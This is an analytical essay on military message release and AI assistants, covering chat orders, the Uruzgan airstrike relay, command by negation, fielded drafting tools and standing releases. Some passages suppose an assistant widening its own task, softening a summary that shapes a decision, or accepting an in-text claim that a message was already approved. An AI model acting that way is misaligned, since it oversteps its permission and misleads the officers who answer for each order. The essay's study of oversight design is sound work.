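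Recipients confirm chat orders informally with a short typed reply, and a careful watch officer follows an important order with a radio call or a written fragmentary order. Chat leaves a better record than speech because the log contains every word and the time. But the log records only what people typed, so if an officer posts "approved" after several questions, someone reading it a month later may be unable to tell which question the officer was answering.

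A chat message reaches everyone in the chat room as soon as the writer presses Enter. Ordinary chat programs have no draft stage where someone else could review the text, so anyone who can write in the room can also send to it. A headquarters can agree to separate drafting from release, for example by letting only the watch officer post orders while others suggest wording in person, but the software does not enforce the agreement.

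Chat software can restrict who posts. IRC rooms have a moderated mode in which only operators and users who have been given "voice" can post. The newer XMPP protocol, to which the Navy and the Defense Information Systems Agency were planning to move, similarly lets "visitors" read a moderated room but not write in it. An assistant with visitor status could follow the discussion, notice that a convoy's route had changed and prepare a fragmentary order for the watch officer, but it could not post the order in the room.

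### Chat messages before the Uruzgan airstrike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. The commander of a US special forces team nearby believed that the vehicles were carrying insurgents who meant to attack. Major General Timothy McHale led the US military's investigation, whose report describes how information reached the commander.

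A Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada had been following the vehicles for hours. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room, where a coordinator passed their messages on to the pilot and camera operator. The crew then spoke by radio to a controller with the special forces team, who informed the commander.

The analysts reported possible children, but the crew doubted it. The crew told the controller about two possible children, and when he asked how old they were, the pilot described them as more like adolescents. The team on the ground thought an adolescent could be a fighter. The commander approved the strike without seeing what the analysts had written.

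McHale blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. He also found that higher command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

None of the chat messages was an order, and none needed approval for release. Requiring approval might have made things worse, since a releasing officer in Florida would have delayed the warning about children. The relay failed because someone shortened or softened the report at each step, and the person with the authority to approve the strike received the last version. An AI assistant that summarises a busy room for a commander would occupy the same position as the coordinator and the crew. If its summary read "several adults, some younger", the assistant would have changed the decision without sending anything outside the headquarters. Linking each line of the summary to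 the original message would at least let the commander check it.

### Command by negation

Under the US Navy's practice of command by negation, a subordinate commander who has been given a task announces an intended action and carries it out unless the superior objects. The superior keeps control without anyone having to approve each action. Some of the announcements begin "UNODIR", short for "unless otherwise directed".

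The practice is part of the Navy's composite warfare doctrine. The officer commanding a group of ships divides its defence among subordinates, with one responsible for air threats, for instance, and another for submarines. A sea-skimming missile can appear over the horizon about a minute before it hits, so the air defence commander cannot wait for permission to fire. The senior officer follows events and steps in only to stop or change what a subordinate is doing.

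If the captain is asleep, busy or cut off when the fuel order is ready, the order stays in the queue if it requires release, but goes out under command by negation. Release therefore tends to fail through delay, while command by negation tends to fail by allowing an action that the superior would have stopped but did not notice in time. Which failure is worse depends on the message. A late warning of an air attack may lead to deaths, whereas making fuel trucks wait ten minutes usually does no harm beyond the delay.

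Negation also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook when applying the idea elsewhere. The subordinate must already have authority for that kind of action. The announcement must reach the superior early enough for an objection to get back in time, and someone must be reading it. The Navy gives this freedom to officers it has trained and selected for the post, and who are accountable for how they use it.

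The Army's 1940 manual gave subordinates narrower authority than negation does. A commander who could not comply with an order because of an emergency or a change in the situation had to report that to the superior. If reporting was impossible, the commander was to act on personal judgement and the superior's known policy, and to report as soon as practicable. The subordinate acted first because the superior was out of reach, whereas under negation the superior is listening and chooses not to intervene.

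An assistant that works by negation would be simple to build. It could post "Sending fuel order in five minutes unless stopped" and start a timer. An officer might manage one such notice an hour, but an assistant can produce forty. Each one takes up the officer's attention, and if the officer ignores them all, forty orders go out. Silence also leaves no record of who was watching, whereas Harrier's "no objection" reply at least shows that somebody answered. An assistant that waits for that reply is no longer working by negation, because the officer has to act before the message goes out.

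### Which channels keep the drafter and releaser apart

Formal messages separate the drafter from the authoriser the most, followed by written orders, spoken orders and chat. Chat does, however, leave a better record than spoken orders.

| Channel | What separates drafting from issuing | Access that leaves the decision with an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal message | A distinct act of release, which a server can require | An account that can only draft |
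| Written order | A signature on a text the staff has prepared | Editing rights on the draft, but no signing credential and no right to distribute |
| Spoken order | Usually nothing at the time; a written copy may follow | Notes for the officer to speak from, and drafts of the written copy |
| Chat | Nothing, unless the unit adds its own procedure | Reading only, with suggested posts shown to an officer outside the room |

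A written order comes second because its signature is only as reliable as the way the unit distributes it. If the battalion emails orders as ordinary attachments, an assistant with access to the mailing list can type the commander's name in the signature block and send the file. It will look like every other order, so recipients who are used to typed names will have no reason to question it, and no one will discover that the signed original is missing unless they check the files. A digital signature on the document would remove most of this risk, provided recipients check it.

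The ranking of the last two is debatable, because a commander who speaks without preparation both drafts and issues the message, as an officer typing in chat does. Speech ranks slightly higher because the staff often prepares the words beforehand and the signed copy provides a second check afterwards. Listeners may also recognise the commander's voice, but that protection would disappear if the battalion let an assistant speak on the radio net with a synthetic voice.

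The word "access" can cover different permissions. A user with write access to the formal message system may only be able to draft messages, but anyone who can write in a chat room can also send. A battalion that connects one assistant to both, with what looks like the same setting, has therefore let it send messages directly in chat but only draft them in the formal system. If the captain holds back the fuel order in the formal system, the assistant could still post the new crossroads in the company's chat room, and the drivers would have no obvious reason to wait for the signed version.

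## What AI assistants draft and send for military staffs

In 2026 American staffs used AI assistants to draft operation orders, warning orders (advance notice of an order, so that subordinate units can start to prepare), staff estimates and after-action reports. In almost every published description, the assistant's work ends with a draft. None shows a fielded assistant issuing an order or releasing a formal message without a person involved, but several leave unclear what the software could send.

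An assistant can draft a message, check existing text, transmit a message after a person approves it, or send one without approval. A system that only drafts does not change the releasing officer's role. One that sends without approval has, in effect, the direct-send right that some roles have in Isode's Harrier.

### A brigade order drafted from speech

The most detailed account is a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains on the staff of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division. It describes how the brigade used AI during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana.

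One staff used an AI tool to write the first draft of a brigade operation order. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, covering the terrain, routes, objectives and what might happen if the plan had to change. The intelligence and fire support officers added details from their own fields. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and the AI tool turned the transcript into a draft in the Army's format. The staff had the draft 30 minutes later.

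The brigade produced three complete operation orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours. The captains say this complied with the Army's one-third rule for planning time, which implies the battalions had at least 46 hours left. If the order drafted from speech also took 23 hours, the staff had about ten hours to correct and finish it. A battalion changing a fuel delivery three hours ahead has less than three hours to do the same.

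The staff used AI in four other ways:

- When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. The brigade issued a complete warning order to its battalions within an hour.
- A separate tool drafted the mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require. The operations officer started from this draft instead of a folder of notes.
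- Once the officers had settled the plan, AI drafted order paragraphs, timelines and other products, and helped the staff keep them consistent as the plan changed.
- The brigade's executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The executive officer then put them to the staff.

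The executive officer's questions were the only check, but they tested the plan and would not have revealed a wrong unit name in the order.

The plans officer developed courses of action, the possible ways the brigade might fight, at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without using AI. The brigade also did not use AI to determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The captains consider all of these impossible to delegate to a machine. An officer had to sign each order, but the captains do not describe how the signed orders reached the battalions.

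It is less clear who drafted them. The captains say the software put what the officers had said into the required format and did not invent the plan. On that view, the plans officer has a good claim to be the drafter, and the software did a typist's work. But the AI tools also added things the officer never said, which a typist does not normally do.

### The errors in the brigade's drafts

The captains report four kinds of error:

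- wrong unit designations;
- inverted phase lines, which are lines on a map that commanders use to control and report movement;
- invented names for control measures (the lines, points and areas marked on a map), which sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order;
- time and distance calculations that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes.

According to the captains, any one of these errors in a published order could have led soldiers to fire on their own side, miss a link-up or lose coordination at a critical moment. In the fuel case, a 30-minute error could leave the trucks waiting at a crossroads with no company to meet them.

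The errors also appeared in well-written text. A reader has to look for a control measure's name in the original order to tell whether it was invented, and redo the calculation to check a travel time. The drafting rules in ACP 121 would not catch either mistake.

The section chiefs, who head staff sections such as intelligence or logistics, caught the errors. The captains credit their training and their refusal to treat AI output as validated. Several specialists therefore examined the drafts, so the commander did not have to find every mistake alone. The captain in the fuel case may be the only person who reads the draft, and may have only a few minutes to do it.

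This is the participants' own account, and the exercise had no control group. The captains say they worked faster than most brigade staffs but give no figures for other brigades. Lajeunesse was the brigade's innovation officer as well as a planner, so the group had some stake in the result. The captains' list of errors can include only those somebody noticed, and they give no total. The list shows that these tools make mistakes that matter in an order, but not how often they make them or how many reached the battalions.

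The tools also ran on an unclassified network with a good connection, and the captains warn that the tools may not be usable in combat. They want brigades to rehearse planning without AI. They argue that before adopting it, a brigade needs version control, a single authoritative copy of its information and a named person to validate each type of product.

Other staffs report similar uses in less detail. The logistics section of the 1st Armored Division uses AI to write first drafts of operation orders. Its chief says this saves roughly five days of preparation. Moore (2026), in *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, also quotes an operations officer who says people still need to refine the final products. Moore works in the division's public affairs office and does not explain how the time saved was measured.

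Military staffs have adopted AI assistants unevenly. Canter (2026), drawing on experience as a staff officer in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence community, writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that typical Pentagon staff officers do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956. Canter wants much more automation but warns that too much would break the chain of human accountability.

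### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

GenAI.mil is the Department of War's portal to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026.

Since March 2026, Gemini users on the portal have also been able to use Agent Designer. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent to do it. Users do not need programming skills, and they can share their agents.

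As of mid-April, Pentagon workers had built over 103,000 AI agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, according to an unnamed Pentagon official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one use of one agent by one person. By November the number of agents had passed half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google.

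These totals are a poor measure of how much staff work the agents do. The April figures average about 11 sessions per agent. Because a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, many others must have had very few. Counts of the portal's users also conflict. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes a senior official who said in September that the portal had 1.7 million users, about half a million of whom used generative AI nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another senior official. On either count, AI drafting has spread well beyond a few experimental units.

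Some of what staff write on the portal commits the department, including the reports to Congress described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Such a report is an official statement by the department, much as a formal message is an official statement by a command, although different rules govern its approval.

The agents are authorised at Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data, and can handle sensitive information at that level. Orders for real operations are usually classified, so a staff could not draft them with these agents. That may change, because the official whom Harper quotes said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

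### Whether a GenAI.mil agent can send a message

Officials have said much more about what the agents write than about what they can send. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes agents that do multi-step tasks and use data from various sources. Its examples are after-action reports, memos and applications for analysing financial data, and it does not mention sending messages. In *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), a Google vice president likewise cites drafts and checklists as examples.

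The official who spoke to Breaking Defense named after-action reports and staff estimates among the most popular uses. The reporter adds that a person is supposed to review the output before submitting it. This instruction to the user gives much weaker protection than a mail account that can only draft, because the software does not stop a user from passing on an unread report.

Two news articles mention email in their own explanations of what AI agents in general can do. Breaking Defense mentions replying to emails, and Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* mentions running an email campaign. These examples can give the impression that GenAI.mil's agents send email, but neither article attributes that ability to an official describing GenAI.mil.

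Google's commercial software lets an AI agent send messages through Gmail and other connected applications, according to Google Cloud's *Use connector actions*. An administrator must first turn on the workflow tool. Google Cloud's *Add Google Calendar and Gmail actions* describes an older Google assistant that asked the user to confirm each email before sending it. Organisations can also build approval into a longer process. Google Cloud's *Workflows overview* gives the example of a report that AI drafts and a user must approve before publication.

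Whether any of this works on GenAI.mil depends on which features the department has turned on and whether it has connected the agents to its mail system. The best public clue is Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed on 24 September 2026. It reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency is still reviewing connectors for Gmail and the Defense Department's version of Office 365 at Impact Level 4, and that authorisation at Level 5 is pending. It also describes connectors as a way to retrieve data, which requires a different permission from sending messages.

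If GenAI.mil followed this guidance, its agents probably could not send email through these connectors in late September. But the guidance also lists Agent Designer as under review at Level 4, and months earlier a Pentagon official had described GenAI.mil's agents as authorised at Level 5. The portal evidently has approvals that Google's general guidance does not reflect, so public documents do not establish whether a GenAI.mil agent can send a message without a person.

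Even if an assistant only drafts messages, its user can send them. Suppose a sergeant builds an agent that writes fragmentary orders, gives it an unclassified exercise order and asks it to write up the change to the fuel delivery. The sergeant then copies the result into an ordinary email and sends it to the company. The mail log lists only the sergeant as the sender, with no record that software wrote the order or that no officer saw it.

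Google's Jonathan Hudgins, who is also an Air Force reserve officer, says the uses he sees are generally low-risk and administrative, and that people still review the output. He said this in AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored. But a defence intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. A rule that people must review drafts is hard to enforce across half a million agents if nobody can follow what each one does.

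OpenAI and Salesforce are also suppliers. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil centres on chat, files, projects and customised assistants, with more features to follow, according to a Pentagon press release quoted by Vincent. In August, Salesforce announced that the department had authorised its agents, which the company calls "autonomous", at Impact Level 5 and that the Army's Human Resources Command had approved them (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). An Impact Level specifies how sensitive the data a system handles may be, so the authorisation does not show whether the agents can write to a soldier without a clerk's approval.

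### Situation reports in Maven

The Marine Corps has changed how units report to their headquarters in a way that makes it harder to identify an act of release. Each unit used to write its situation report as a document, and the headquarters above combined its units' reports into another document. Since 7 July 2026, Marines have had to use ODIN, an application inside Palantir's data and AI platform, the Maven Smart System.

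Accounts of how information enters ODIN differ. Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, describes Marines entering structured data, which the system's AI tools combine into a dashboard for commanders. The Marine Corps press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026) emphasises automatic data entry from existing databases. Both accounts may be correct, but for different fields. When a Marine types in the number of working trucks, someone in the unit has seen the figure, but a general could read a figure taken automatically from a maintenance database before anyone in the unit does.

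The U.S. Marine Corps order that introduced the application, *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), does not specify who must approve a report before it moves up the chain of command. It keeps the existing reporting requirements in force until a revised version replaces them, so a commander may still have to approve each report. Otherwise, the system would work under something like a standing release, which approves a whole class of reports in advance.

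The announcement itself follows the old convention by ending with the name of the lieutenant general who authorised its release. A continuously updating dashboard has no obvious place for such a line, because there is no finished message to sign.

ODIN comes closer than the drafting tools to sending by itself, although it mostly passes on data. The announcement calls it a "digital application" and does not mention AI. More Marines can now use Maven, the platform behind it. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that an agreement dated 1 October opened Maven to every Marine command, on any network its people may use. The earlier licence covered only certain units, on the secret network.

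### From options to orders

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The office that leads it changed its name in November, but its programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials state that the system does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. They do not explain whether a person or software writes the order once a commander has chosen an option, or which of them sends it to the unit that will carry it out. An agent could do this clerical work without selecting any target, so the officials' statement does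 not rule that out.

The Army's COA-GPT is still experimental. It generates and compares courses of action, a part of planning that the 101st Airborne brigade had deliberately kept for its officers. Leaders can direct the software by drawing on a shared map. Soldiers tried it in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The Army's description does not mention the software issuing orders, and a staff would still need to write an order from the option it chose.

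A planning project called Thunderforge has reached the American headquarters for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI sells such agents, and its advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims that they cut planning time by 36 percent. *Media Monitor* (2026) traces the figure to a test with control groups by an unnamed research organisation. The control groups make the test's design stronger than that of the brigade's exercise, but without the underlying study readers cannot judge how the test measured quality or whether the staffs caught the software's mistakes.

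The table sorts the systems by what their public descriptions establish.

| System | Function | Sending |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade's tools | Drafts orders; one use checks the plan | Officers signed the orders; the captains do not describe transmission |
| 1st Armored Division's tools | Drafts orders and summaries | Staff refine the drafts; no sending described |
| Gemini agents on GenAI.mil | Drafts reports, estimates and memos | Not settled |
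| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Drafts documents | Not settled; more features planned |
| Salesforce agents | Supports administrative work | Not settled |
| ODIN | Compiles and shares report data | Passes data upward; who approves it is not settled |
| Agent Network | Drafts options for commanders | Not settled for the orders that follow |
| COA-GPT and Thunderforge | Drafts and compares plans | No sending described |
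| Google's commercial agents | Drafts and sends messages | Can send, with a confirmation step in some versions |

Only Google's commercial software is documented to send a message after a user confirms it. This is also the closest arrangement to military release, since the software prepares the message and a person gives final approval. A command could adopt it with little new technology.

Nearly all the public detail concerns American forces. Terrill says Maven also serves commanders and analysts in allied forces, but that does not show whether allied staffs use it to write or send orders. The three captains say that Russia and China have both prioritised AI for command and control for several years, and that their staffs face much the same paperwork as American ones. They name no Russian or Chinese system, so it is unclear whether either force has an assistant that drafts or sends orders.

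## Whether an AI assistant can hold release authority

An AI assistant can draft a military message, help review it and transmit it, but it should not hold release authority, because nobody can hold software to account for what it sends. But an officer can approve some narrow kinds of message in advance and let software send them, as armed forces have long done with position reports and other messages in fixed formats. What such a standing release can cover depends mostly on how much of the text the software is allowed to vary.

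### What each role requires

Drafting requires skill, and the brigade in Louisiana got usable first drafts from software, though they contained errors. The convention already allows for errors in drafts by having someone other than the drafter release the message. *ACP 121 (G)* calls the drafter a "person", but the word matters little here. Its message form asks for the drafter's branch and telephone number, presumably so that anyone with a question knows whom to ring. An assistant can't usefully take that call, so the form should name the member of staff who asked for the draft and note that software wrote it.

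A reviewer needs to judge a text well. A command can measure at least part of an assistant's judgement by planting errors in old orders and counting how many the assistant finds. The assistant's findings remain advice as long as the releaser is free to overrule them.

Software may soon help with one of the releaser's duties, determining the classification. The Pentagon is starting a pilot programme that will use AI to manage its classification processes, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). A tool of this kind could propose a message's marking, but the officer would still be responsible for it.

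In the strictest form of the role, the transmitting operator must check that someone with authority has approved the message. Ordinary software does this better than a language model. A mail server verifies a digital signature mathematically, whatever the message claims about its own approval. A language model's output depends on the wording, so a line such as "the operations officer has already approved this" might lead it to treat the message as approved. An assistant in this role should have the server verify the signature and accept the result.

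A releaser needs authority to speak for the command and is accountable for using it. An administrator could easily add an AI assistant's account to the list of releasers, and the server would then accept the assistant's approvals just as it accepts the captain's. The dispute is over whether this would give the assistant release authority or only the technical ability to release messages.

### The case against an AI releaser

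The wording of the manuals gives only limited support to the argument that a releasing officer must be human. *ACP 121 (G)* defines the releasing officer as a person, and its form calls for the written signature of "the individual authorised to release the message". But the edition dates from 2004, when no software could write an operation order, so there was no reason to consider a drafter or releaser that was not a person. The manual also calls the drafter a person, so anyone who accepts software as a drafter but not as a releaser needs a reason other than this wording.

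In their article for the Modern War Institute, the three captains from the 101st Airborne call signing orders "nondelegable to machines". Their reason is that command responsibility is, in their view, "the function for which an officer is commissioned" rather than an administrative task. They do not base this on any regulation.

That argument explains who may command better than it explains who may release messages. A chief petty officer in charge of a Navy detachment may have to release messages without holding a commission. Both the chief and the captain hold their authority by appointment from a superior, who can limit it or take it away. The captains were also writing about orders, and signing an order comes close to deciding it. A request for spare parts does not exercise command in the same sense, so their argument applies less well as messages become more routine.

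*Originator, Drafter, Releasing Officer* leaves delegation to the commanding officer, and a commander could physically sign a letter appointing OPS ASSISTANT. But an appointment also imposes duties. Under American military law, a service member who negligently fails to perform a known duty can be punished for dereliction, and that law applies to people, not AI assistants.

The difference matters most after something has gone wrong. If the fuel trucks end up at the wrong crossroads, the battalion commander can ask the captain what the captain knew and checked, and why the order went out anyway. Engineers can examine an assistant's records, and anyone can ask the assistant to explain itself, but the explanation is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the order. Annett and Giordano (2025), of the US National Defense University, argue in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*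 that even a perfect record would not justify the action. It would show how the system got from its data to its output, but "data citation is not moral reasoning".

An AI assistant's accuracy does not settle whether it should release messages. A sceptic might argue that punishment is only a means of getting good messages, so the command should prefer the assistant if it makes fewer mistakes than a captain at the end of a night shift. That is a good reason to let software check drafts. But while the commander stays answerable for everything the unit does, whoever or whatever approves its messages, a human releaser has also accepted the particular message and can be asked about it. If an AI releases the message, the only person left to ask is the commander, who never saw it, and a log entry reading "Released by OPS ASSISTANT" would look like an approval that nobody had given.

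Annett and Giordano's other objection is that a system can exceed the commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". The term is not quite right, since insubordination implies someone who understood the order and could have obeyed it. Armies can discipline such a person, but they have no equivalent for software. The article is a statement of principle, written mainly about the use of force, and gives no figures for how often systems exceed the commander's intent. Its warning is still fair for any assistant that can widen its own task, for example from reporting a closed road to rerouting the trucks.

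Even so, a human releaser may not be doing the job. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical AI adviser that has trained beside a battlegroup commander for years. The commander remains legally and morally responsible for every decision. When the commander is killed, the successor inherits an adviser with far more experience of that battlegroup. If the successor defers to it by instinct, the AI is in command in practice and the human is its proxy. The article's author treats this outcome as a risk to weigh. A captain who releases whatever an AI assistant writes is in the same position as that successor.

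Together, these arguments show that a human must be answerable for each message, but not that this person must approve each one separately.

### Messages that machines already send

Armed forces already let machines send messages that nobody approves one by one. On Link 16, a radio data network that American and allied aircraft, ships and ground units share, each terminal automatically reports its own position and identity in a fixed format several times a minute. Before the mission, planners decide which units will take part and what kinds of message each may send, and someone approves that plan.

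The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, for many years the US Army's main fire-support program, receives requests for fire, compares them with the commander's guidance and can pass them on towards a firing unit. Its operators can set "intervention points", conditions under which the software holds a message until a person has looked at it. If nobody has set one, the software passes the message on without that review. This resembles command by negation, except that the officer objects in advance to a kind of message and need not be watching when it arrives.

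The artillery case offers precedent both for and against giving an AI assistant release authority. Armies automated the forwarding of these messages because a target may be gone in minutes, even though lives depend on them far more directly than on most staff traffic. But the request normally starts with a human observer who has seen something, and soldiers still have to fire the guns. The software in between routes and checks a request in a fixed format but does not write it.

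The idea is older than computers. *ACP 121 (G)* lists flares, coloured lights, cloth panels, whistles and sirens as means of sending pre-arranged signals. If a commander has told the sentries that a red flare means an attack on the east side, the commander has already settled the content of the message, and a sentry only has to recognise when to send it.

The same manual also exempts one class of messages from individual approval. Someone must separately approve each classified message sent unencrypted, except for messages that units do not normally encrypt, such as reports of contact with the enemy. Delaying messages of this class could do serious harm.

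These examples suggest how a standing release could work for an AI assistant. An officer approves a rule, and the software applies it. That officer counts as the releasing officer for every message the rule produces, and the log names both the officer and the rule. There is then a person to question and, if necessary, discipline, which largely meets the objection about answerability, provided the officer could reasonably foresee what messages the rule would produce.

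### When a rule is enough

With a fixed rule, the officer can foresee much of what the software will send. Suppose a battalion has a template that tells a company where and when to refuel, with blanks for the company (one of five), the refuelling point (one of four) and the half-hour slot (one of 48). The template can produce 5 × 4 × 48 = 960 messages, but the officer can check the wording of all of them by reading one sentence and 57 entries. A further rule can stop the software from sending two companies to the same point at once.

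A language model that writes the same message freely has no such list. It may add a sentence about the route, promise extra fuel or mention where another unit is parked, and the result is still a supply message. An officer who approved "routine supply messages" approved only a category, because the model writes new text each time.

Human clerks with direct-send rights can also write whatever they like under a label. Commands accept this because the clerk answers for the text and is in effect a minor releaser. If an assistant has the same permission, the only person left to answer for the text is the officer who set up the rule, who has never seen the message.

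Testing helps, but it only gives an estimate of the error rate. If an officer reads 1,000 test messages and finds no serious error, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 (the usual 95 per cent bound), provided that real traffic resembles the test. An assistant that sends 40 messages a day could still send a serious error about every eight days. A command might accept this for reminders about vehicle inspections, but it should not accept it for orders to move.

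A template, a short list of addressees and a routine subject each close part of the gap.

The template is the most useful safeguard, provided the software can only choose among approved values. The benefit is lost if the template includes a box for free-text remarks, or if the assistant fills in the blanks from its own reading of an email, since a correctly formatted message can still give the wrong time. Some fixed forms are also unsuitable because of what they mean. In *ACP 121 (G)* an acknowledgement has three parts: the word YOUR or the originator's designator, the reference of the message and the word ACKNOWLEDGED. Software could produce this perfectly, but an acknowledgement means that the addressee has understood the purpose of the message, and software cannot confirm that on an officer's behalf. A confirmation of delivery, which the manual treats separately, means only that the message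 arrived, and a machine can establish that by itself.

A short address list limits who can be misled, but it doesn't control what they read. The manual's normal rule is a sensible starting point. Originators write to units within their own command organisation, and send messages meant for anyone outside it to the appropriate senior authority, who relays them. A standing release should stay within that organisation, though even there one wrong order to a single company can be serious.

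A message's subject is the weakest limit on an assistant's permission to release it. *ACP 121 (G)* gives supply requests and movement messages as examples of Routine traffic, "except when time factors dictate use of a higher precedence". Somebody has to notice when time factors apply, and if the assistant does this, it is judging whether its own message falls within the permission.

Whether the message is a report or an order also matters. A mistaken report can mislead a headquarters, but somebody there may query it before acting, whereas recipients of an order are supposed to act on it.

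### Two standing releases compared

The battalion could reasonably approve automatic release of a daily fuel report on a training exercise. At 06:00 the software sends brigade headquarters one message stating how much fuel each company holds. Each company enters its own figure, and the software checks that the figures add up to the total and that none exceeds the capacity of the fuel tanks. If a figure is missing, or has changed by more than a fifth since the day before, the software holds the message for the captain. The captain has already approved the wording, the single addressee and the classification, and has considered whether the combined figures reveal more than any one of them.

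This design leaves the assistant little to do, as tends to be the case where standing release is safest. A short conventional program could send the report and would be easier to check. An assistant is needed only if the companies report in ordinary sentences and the number has to be extracted from them. If a company then wrote "nearly full", the assistant should send the report back to the company rather than turn the phrase into a figure.

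Suppose the captain instead approves this permission: "The assistant may issue Routine fragmentary orders on supply to companies of this battalion." It looks limited because it specifies a subject, a precedence and a short list of addressees, and the order follows a standard format. The assistant then reads that a road is closed and sends a fuel order that names a new crossroads and moves the time two hours earlier.

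The permission failed almost at once because the assistant chose the precedence label. *ACP 121 (G)* lists messages about the immediate movement of ground forces under Priority, so the order was probably never Routine. The format did not restrict the order's content either, because a fragmentary order has blanks that accept any text. When the captain approved this class of messages, nobody knew about the road, so the captain could not have foreseen the order.

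| | Daily fuel report | Supply orders by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Fixed; only the figures vary | New each time |
| Source of the facts | Entries made by the companies | Whatever the assistant has read |
| Choice of precedence | The captain, once | The assistant, every time |
| Effect of a mistake | Brigade has a wrong figure, which it can query | Trucks and soldiers go to the wrong place |
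| What the captain approved | The message, apart from its figures | A description of the message |

The battalion can still get some of the speed it wants if the original order names an alternative crossroads and time, and gives the military police and the fuel company their tasks for both cases. If the road closes, the software sends a message with one fixed meaning, "Use the alternative", much as the sentry fires the flare. The commander has approved its content in advance. The watch officer should still decide whether the road has really closed, unless the battalion has another source it trusts as much.

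A standing release also needs an end date. The Marine Corps' practice is to renew delegated signatures every year and whenever the commander changes, and this would suit a standing release too. The Cove's scenario gives a further reason to require renewal under a new commander, who should not inherit permissions along with the predecessor's software. The release should also end when the model is replaced by a new version, because the officer tested the old one. It should also cap the number of messages. Annett and Giordano warn of automated systems that react to one another faster than people can follow, and this could happen on a smaller scale between two headquarters whose assistants are allowed to query and correct each other's reports.

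### What present policy covers

The American rule that people usually cite on military AI, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It does not deal with messages. Its central definition concerns a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An assistant that reroutes fuel trucks does not select or engage targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, describes the directive as having detailed protocols for missiles and drones but none specific to the use and testing of AI.

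On 5 June 2026 the President signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no new text appears to be public.

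The two papers propose different changes to the directive. *Defining Autonomy* would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to software that commands munitions and can select and engage targets by itself. An agent that chose a target and sent the fire order to a gun would then fall under the directive, but one that sent the fuel order still would not. At one point the paper goes further and includes any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that could include an assistant that sends trucks down a road the artillery is about to shell. The Just Security paper favours tighter definitions and no wholesale change, which would probably leave ordinary orders outside the directive.

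The presidential memorandum covers more than weapons. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it requires fielded AI systems to be steerable and controllable, and to preserve clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. An AI releaser with no named officer responsible for it would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, though a standing release with a named officer could fit. The principle is too general for a battalion to work out from it which messages need individual approval.

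Two narrower rules are relevant to messages. The Joint Chiefs require the originating organisation to approve each message, and the Pentagon requires independent authorisation for software. Neither rule mentions approving text in advance, before a language model has written it. A strict reader could say that the requirement to approve each message rules this out, while a lenient reader could say that an organisation approves every message in a class when it approves the class.

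Until somebody settles this, commands will have to write their own rules. The three captains recommend putting the limits into a unit's standing procedures before it has to apply them under operational pressure. They would also prohibit AI from producing anything that needs an approving authority without explicit human validation. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a paper on the confusion around the term "agentic AI", proposes questions that such a procedure should answer. Two that apply closely to release are what the system may start by itself and what needs human approval, and who is responsible when it acts.

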